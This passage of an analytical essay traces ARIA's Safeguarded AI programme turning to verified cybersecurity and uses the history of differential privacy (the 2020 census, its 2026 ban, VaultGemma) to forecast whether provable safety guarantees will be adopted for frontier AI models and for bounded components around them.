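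Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, his co-author on the framework, took over as director. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's new plan from May 2026, moves the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann writes in the plan that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely", without explaining why, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient.

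The tools are meant for large groups of AI agents that write proofs in parallel. They include a common language for many kinds of mathematical model and a database that can require a proof before it accepts a change. Ammann expects people to spend their time on specifications and assumptions, because errors there would undermine everything else. Some of the critics' concerns remain open problems in the plan, including how an outsider can know that a proof describes the system in use.

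### Why ARIA chose cybersecurity

The first applications are now in cybersecurity. Ammann (2026) argues in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that AI helps attackers and defenders find errors about equally, but defenders also need time to install each repair. A proof can rule out a whole class of errors at once. Dalrymple's favoured example was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

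Cybersecurity also largely avoids the problem of modelling the world. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, limits the task to attacks made by "sending bits through wires". The model then has to describe code, hardware and network messages, all of which people designed. ARIA excludes phishing, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers and physical attacks. It estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30% to 40% of the total cost of cyberattacks.

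ARIA planned to fund three to six teams with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, plus a separate team of attackers. The teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one week of attacks and one week to review the results. ARIA says it includes the attacks because a specification may be incomplete and real attackers may use routes that the threat model leaves out. DARPA's HACMS programme used professional attackers in the same way.

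By December 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The call remains open to teams that build verified software. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October as the cut-off for the autumn round and 30 November for decisions. Later proposals go into the next round, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page doesn't yet give dates for it.

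### What survived

| Part of the 2024 plan | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tools for world models, specifications and proofs | Expanded |
| Ways for the public to help set acceptable risks | Kept |
| An organization to develop specialized AI for the workflow | Cancelled |
| AI control of physical systems with proved safety limits | First projects continue, second round dropped, still a later aim |
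| International agreement to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers | No longer a focus |

None of this shows that the framework failed. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area before the main work began because general-purpose AI was improving so quickly. The same progress has made proofs much easier to write, which removes one of the main obstacles to the framework. The argument about consensus is political. Developers who can earn more without a gatekeeper might not adopt one even if it worked perfectly, which is close to Hatfield-Dodds's point about competition.

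The change leaves the most ambitious claims untested. No organization has yet shown that a gatekeeper can run a grid better than existing controllers, with a proved limit on harm that covers the physical system. The cybersecurity projects could show that AI makes verified software practical on a much larger scale, but they would provide less evidence about whether anyone can model patients, customers or an economy well enough for a proof to be useful. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann has not decided whether to open another call that year for applications beyond cybersecurity.

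## Whether past adoption predicts the future of safety guarantees

Nobody has yet deployed a frontier AI system (one of the most capable general-purpose models) with a proved limit on the harm it can do. Forecasts about such guarantees therefore have to draw on what happened to earlier ones. The argument from history has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A guarantee spreads when its specification is short and stable, users have little to prove, one proof serves many uses, failures are costly or a rule demands the proof, and users lose little speed or accuracy. It also helps if existing methods don't prevent the same failures and if the guaranteed product easily replaces the old one.
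2. Certified image classifiers lack several of these advantages, and companies rarely use them.
3. A guarantee on everything a frontier model does would lack even more of them.
4. Bounded components around the model, such as the software that controls which files an AI agent can open, have most of them.
5. Guarantees on whole frontier models will therefore stay rare, while guarantees on bounded components will spread.

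The conditions in the first premise come mainly from software and hardware, where successful guarantees reduce performance very little. Differential privacy is a harder test of those conditions because the US government adopted it for the 2020 census even though it makes results less accurate.

### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Cynthia Dwork and others defined it in 2006. Take any two data sets that differ only in one person's record, and any set of possible results:

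P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record) + δ

In differential privacy, the parameter ε sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values protect people better. A second parameter, δ, is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, one person's participation can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. This holds however much an attacker knows about everyone else.

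A differentially private program usually adds random noise to its results. One person can change a head count by at most 1, so the standard method for a single count adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, where ε is the privacy parameter. If ε is 0.5, the published count is off by two people on average. That is 10% of a hamlet of 20 people but only 0.002% of a city of 100,000, so small places lose the most accuracy. The values of ε also add up across counts of the same people. An agency that publishes 100 such counts, each with an ε of 0.1, has a total ε of 10.

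Randomized smoothing is closely related to differential privacy, which adds noise so that one person's record can't noticeably change the result. Smoothing adds noise so that a small change to a picture can't change the answer. Cullen and colleagues note that some smoothing certificates use the mathematics of differential privacy directly.

### The 2020 census

Federal law requires the US Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential but doesn't prescribe differential privacy. The Bureau chose it under John Abowd, then its chief scientist. According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), officials said faster computers, voter lists and commercial databases had made it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous statistics.

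The Bureau added noise to the detailed figures that states use to draw voting districts, but not to the state totals, which determine each state's seats in Congress. In a test version from April 2021, ε was 10.3 for the data on people. Many users found the test data too inaccurate, and the Bureau raised ε to 17.14 for the final version, with another 2.47 for the data on housing. Its accuracy target required the published share of the largest racial or ethnic group in areas of at least 500 people to be within 5 percentage points of the share in the original count at least 95% of the time.

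These values of ε give a bound, e^ε, of about 30,000 for the test version and 28 million for the final one, so the final guarantee allows one person's answers to make a result up to 28 million times as likely. The real risk is probably far lower, since the bound covers all the tables together and assumes an attacker who knows everyone else's answers. But the proof doesn't show that the risk is lower. When users objected to the lost accuracy, the Bureau kept the guarantee but weakened it by raising ε.

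Alabama had sued to block the method, but the case ended without stopping it, and states drew their districts from the noisy data. Disputes continued after publication, and in 2025 America First Legal, a conservative law group, sued to force the release of new census results. A court ruled that the deadline had passed, and the group refiled its case, which now challenges a different statistical technique.

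The Trump administration then ended the practice. The Department of Commerce's order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), in force since 4 June, bans random noise in all new statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies may publish less detailed figures or, as a last resort, withhold them. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) notes that the order took effect without public comment and calls it unprecedented, as far as its authors know.

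Besides differential privacy, the ban covers synthetic data and the older practice of swapping records, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). Johnson and Bowen write in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the ban moves the Bureau closer to its 1980 census standards. The Bureau had called those standards insufficient after simulating attacks that reconstructed and identified people's records.

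The Department of Commerce says that noise undermined public confidence in its statistics. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) replies that modern methods often give more accurate data than rounding does. Suppose 100 city blocks each have three residents over 90, and the Bureau rounds every figure to the nearest ten. Each figure becomes zero, and anyone who adds them up also gets zero instead of 300. With noise of two people per block on average, many of the errors cancel, and the sum would typically be off by 20 to 30. (This assumes that the Bureau leaves negative figures as they are.)

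Rural areas may lose the most from the ban. Kansas has 33 counties with fewer than 4,000 people, and the association warns that even county figures may be hard to publish there. It adds that some critics of the 2020 method also oppose the ban. Abowd expects most people who draw voting districts to find the coarser data unusable.

Despite the ban, the Census Bureau will keep adding noise to its statistics on jobs and employers until its data-sharing agreements with some states change. These statistics rely on state unemployment insurance records, and those states require the protection in writing as a condition of sharing them.

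### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. At each step, the training program capped the influence of each of about 518,000 text sequences, combined their contributions and added noise. The cap limits the effect of a training example much as a Lipschitz constant limits the effect of a change in the input.

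The guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. It looks much stronger than the census guarantee because e^ε is at most about 7.4, but it protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than people. Someone whose address appears in many sequences has less protection. The training data could also contain up to seven copies of the same document. For seven copies of one sequence, the simplest bound raises ε to 14 and e^ε to about 1.2 million.

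Sinha and colleagues tested about a million training passages and found none that VaultGemma reproduced, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model had memorized some. The table shows how much accuracy VaultGemma lost in exchange. Random guessing would score about 25% on the first two tests.

| Test | VaultGemma (%) | Gemma 3, same size, no privacy guarantee (%) | GPT-2, from 2019 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
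| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation of a text (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 also benefited from newer training methods, so privacy doesn't explain the whole gap. Sinha and colleagues say private models are comparable in usefulness to ordinary models from about five years earlier.

Private training also leads to more false statements. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of correct claims in encyclopedia articles written by models. VaultGemma was less accurate than the Gemma models without a privacy guarantee. The researchers also trained an older model, GPT-J, on new Wikipedia articles. Its score on AI topics rose from 32.9% to 37.7% with ordinary training but was 31.6% with private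 training at an ε of 8, so private training brought no measurable gain on those topics. The researchers found that the noise spreads a model's predictions over more possible words, including wrong ones.

Nobody seems to have required VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee. Sinha and colleagues give research as their main motive and mention no customer or regulator who asked for it. Until someone relies on the proof in a deployed system, VaultGemma counts as research use. Differential privacy has been more widely adopted for narrower tasks. Apple and Google, for example, use it to collect usage statistics from phones, because the noise it adds largely averages out over millions of users.

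### What the census changes in the argument

Differential privacy meets several of the conditions. Its specification is one inequality, which has hardly changed since 2006 and doesn't depend on what the data mean. Researchers need to prove a method private only once, and agencies can then use it on any data set. Confidentiality law gave the Census Bureau a strong reason to act, although it didn't specify a method.

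But the Census Bureau used differential privacy in 2020 even though it made the data less accurate, and lost accuracy had seemed nearly enough to prevent adoption on its own. This was probably possible because the people who lost accuracy didn't make the decision. A state that disliked the noise could sue the Bureau, but it had no other census to use. Google's customers can choose another model, and no commercial model comparable to the leading ones is known to have been trained the way VaultGemma was.

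The first premise therefore needs amending. A guarantee that reduces accuracy can spread if an institution can impose it on the people who lose accuracy. It may not last, because the loss creates opponents and a later official can withdraw the guarantee. This lesson comes from one case, and the 2026 order had political as well as statistical causes, but it also fits the Orange Book, which never required most government departments to buy the proved systems.

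### Four cases against the conditions

The table compares certified image classifiers, the verified kernel seL4, the 2020 census and an imagined guarantee on a whole frontier system.

| Condition | Certified image classifier | Verified kernel | Differential privacy in the census | Guarantee on a frontier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, stable specification | Yes, but only for small changes | No | Yes | No |
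| Little proof work for the user | Partly | Yes, for the kernel itself | Mostly | No |
| Reuse | Little | Yes | Yes | Little, since each new model needs a new proof |
| Costly failure or mandate | Rarely | In some uses | Partly | Costly failure, no mandate |
| Little loss of speed, accuracy or features | No | Yes | No, for small areas | Probably not |
| Prevents noticeable failures that other methods miss | Rarely | In some uses | Disputed | Yes, if it existed |
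| Easily replaces the old product | No | Partly | Partly | Unknown |
| Result so far | Rare | Specialized uses | Adopted, then banned | Does not exist |

These are rough judgements, and for three of the four cases the outcome was already known. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because the kernel and the census score about equally but had different outcomes. The kernel has a small, lasting group of users, while the census reached the whole country before a single order ended it. Seven yes-or-no conditions allow 128 combinations, and the history of formal methods offers only about a dozen well-documented cases, so many different lists of conditions would fit equally well.

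There is good evidence that certified classifiers are rare, but weaker evidence about why. The networks at CERN's LHCb experiment help explain why, because physicists adopted them and they had most of the advantages that image classifiers lack. For ordinary classifiers, the biggest weakness may be that users can do little with the guarantee. Cullen and colleagues argue that users can currently learn something reliable only from a missing certificate, which shows that the classifier's answer may be easy to change.

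Companies could have adopted certified classifiers and mostly chose not to. That history isn't yet relevant to frontier models, because nobody has produced a guarantee on a frontier model's overall behaviour for companies to accept or reject. This is reason enough to forecast that such guarantees will stay rare for the next few years. The history will become relevant once someone offers one, but by then the accuracy lost and the effort required may be quite different from anything in the table.

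Bounded components have the best prospects. Engineers can specify which files a program may open or which messages a device must ignore, and the same proof can serve every model that runs inside those limits. ARIA's turn towards verified software fits this pattern. Ammann adds that other organizations must be willing to act on the proof, a condition the table leaves out. A regulator might have to accept a supplier's proof without seeing the supplier's confidential code, and the methods for doing this still need work.

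A verified component also protects against less. One that stops an AI agent from reading a password file can't stop it from giving a user dangerous advice. Even if such components became universal, the proofs wouldn't cover most of what people fear from frontier AI.

### Objections to the inference

A forecast based on past adoption depends on which cases count as similar. Formal methods suggest slow adoption, but web encryption suggests the opposite. For years, most websites were unencrypted. Then Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, began issuing the digital certificates that encrypted sites need, free and automatically, and browser makers started marking unencrypted pages as insecure. Between mid-2017 and early 2020, the share of page loads with encryption rose from 58% to 81%.

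Web encryption met nearly all the conditions by then, so it supports the first premise. It also shows how quickly a guarantee can spread once the last obstacles disappear and a few powerful companies promote it. A forecast based on the slow years before 2015 would have been badly wrong. The conditions therefore predict adoption better than the average speed of past adoption does, but only when we can tell in advance whether a new guarantee will meet them.

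Most of the historical evidence concerns thousands of companies that decided separately. Only a handful of laboratories build frontier systems, so one law, or an agreement among a few executives, could take adoption from zero to nearly universal. Surveys of ordinary software developers provide little evidence about that possibility.

The strongest objection to a long-range forecast is that governments could require guarantees that developers would not adopt voluntarily. The US census supports this objection, since the Census Bureau applied differential privacy to data for the whole country even though it was unpopular. But the Bureau could do so because the method already existed. A law can require a proof only if someone knows what to prove and how to prove it. Current laws instead require safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, which developers can already provide. The objection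 also justifies more optimism about guarantees for bounded components, because a legislature could require a verified barrier around AI agents much sooner than a proof about the models themselves.

AI systems can now search for errors that ordinary users seldom encounter, and a failure of a frontier system could harm far more people than a faulty printer driver. Past adoption decisions, made when the risks were lower, may therefore understate future demand for guarantees. Intel changed its methods after one expensive mistake, and an AI disaster could persuade governments to accept large losses of performance for the sake of guarantees.

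The guarantees governments could demand after an AI disaster would still depend on which specifications existed. When Intel turned to proofs after 1994, an international standard had already defined correct arithmetic for nine years. Governments would have specifications for memory safety and access control, but none for harmless behaviour. They might require verified containment, stricter tests or a halt to deployment, and the last two don't need a proof.

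AI has already made proving properties of software much less work, so any forecast based on 20 person-years for a kernel is out of date. Proof effort is now a much smaller obstacle for bounded components. The improvement helps much less with a neural network when the desired property is false or nobody can state it.

Two further pressures favour the original conclusion. The first is competition. If a guarantee on behaviour reduced a model's abilities as much as VaultGemma's guarantee on training data did, a laboratory that adopted it alone would be selling a model only as capable as one from five years earlier. A law could impose the same loss on all its domestic competitors, but not on those abroad. The loss may shrink, and Sinha and colleagues expect better training methods to reduce it for privacy. A guarantee on behaviour might also reduce abilities less, but nobody has measured the effect.

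Frontier safety also lacks an agreed specification. Differential privacy had a precise definition 14 years before the 2020 census, and people still fought over the value of ε and whether to use the method at all. If researchers agreed on a comparable definition for frontier safety in 2027 and adoption took as long, the first national use would come in about 2041. AI could shorten the technical work considerably, but people would still have to settle their disagreement over acceptable losses.

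Past adoption is a reliable guide to the future of safety guarantees for whole frontier models until about 2028, mainly because there are no such guarantees to adopt. It is a much weaker guide for the 2030s, when a law or a new kind of proof could change the situation. The forecast that verified components will spread has better historical support, but it also depends on laboratories wanting them.

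### Predictions that could fail

The percentages below are rough estimates. The first two predictions are close to certain, so they would add little support to the inference if they came true, but if either failed, that would be strong evidence against it. The other three are better tests of the inference.

1. **No proof for a whole frontier model by the end of 2028 (97%).** No developer of a leading general-purpose model will publish a proved upper limit on its harmful behaviour in open-ended use. A limit estimated from a sample of prompts would not count. The prediction fails if a developer publishes the specification, the assumptions and a proof that outsiders can check.

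2. **No leading model with differential privacy throughout its training by the end of 2028 (97%).** The prediction fails if Anthropic, OpenAI or Google releases its most capable public model with a stated ε of 10 or less for all its training data. That would show that a laboratory can offer a costly guarantee and still compete, or that the guarantee no longer costs much.

3. **Certified networks mainly in systems with few inputs by the end of 2029 (80%).** Among publicly documented systems in which someone relies on a network's proved bound, most will have networks with fewer than 100 inputs, such as sensor readings. The prediction fails if half or more process photographs, sound or text. Fewer than five documented systems would be too few for a fair test.

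4. **Verified barriers around AI agents by the end of 2028 (60%).** At least two of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will announce that a formally verified component confines agents in one of their products, and will publish the property that it proves. If fewer do so even though proofs have become cheap, then proof effort was not the main obstacle, and the premise about bounded components is too optimistic.

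5. **No differential privacy in the 2030 census data for voting districts, due by April 2031 (75%).** The Census Bureau plans to release a demonstration of its new methods in mid-2027, which will give an early sign of how much detail survives. A new president could revoke the ban in 2029, so the result will depend partly on an election. The prediction fails if the Bureau publishes the district data with a stated ε. A return to the method after a ban would suggest that a legal duty of confidentiality can sustain a guarantee even when many of its users dislike the cost.
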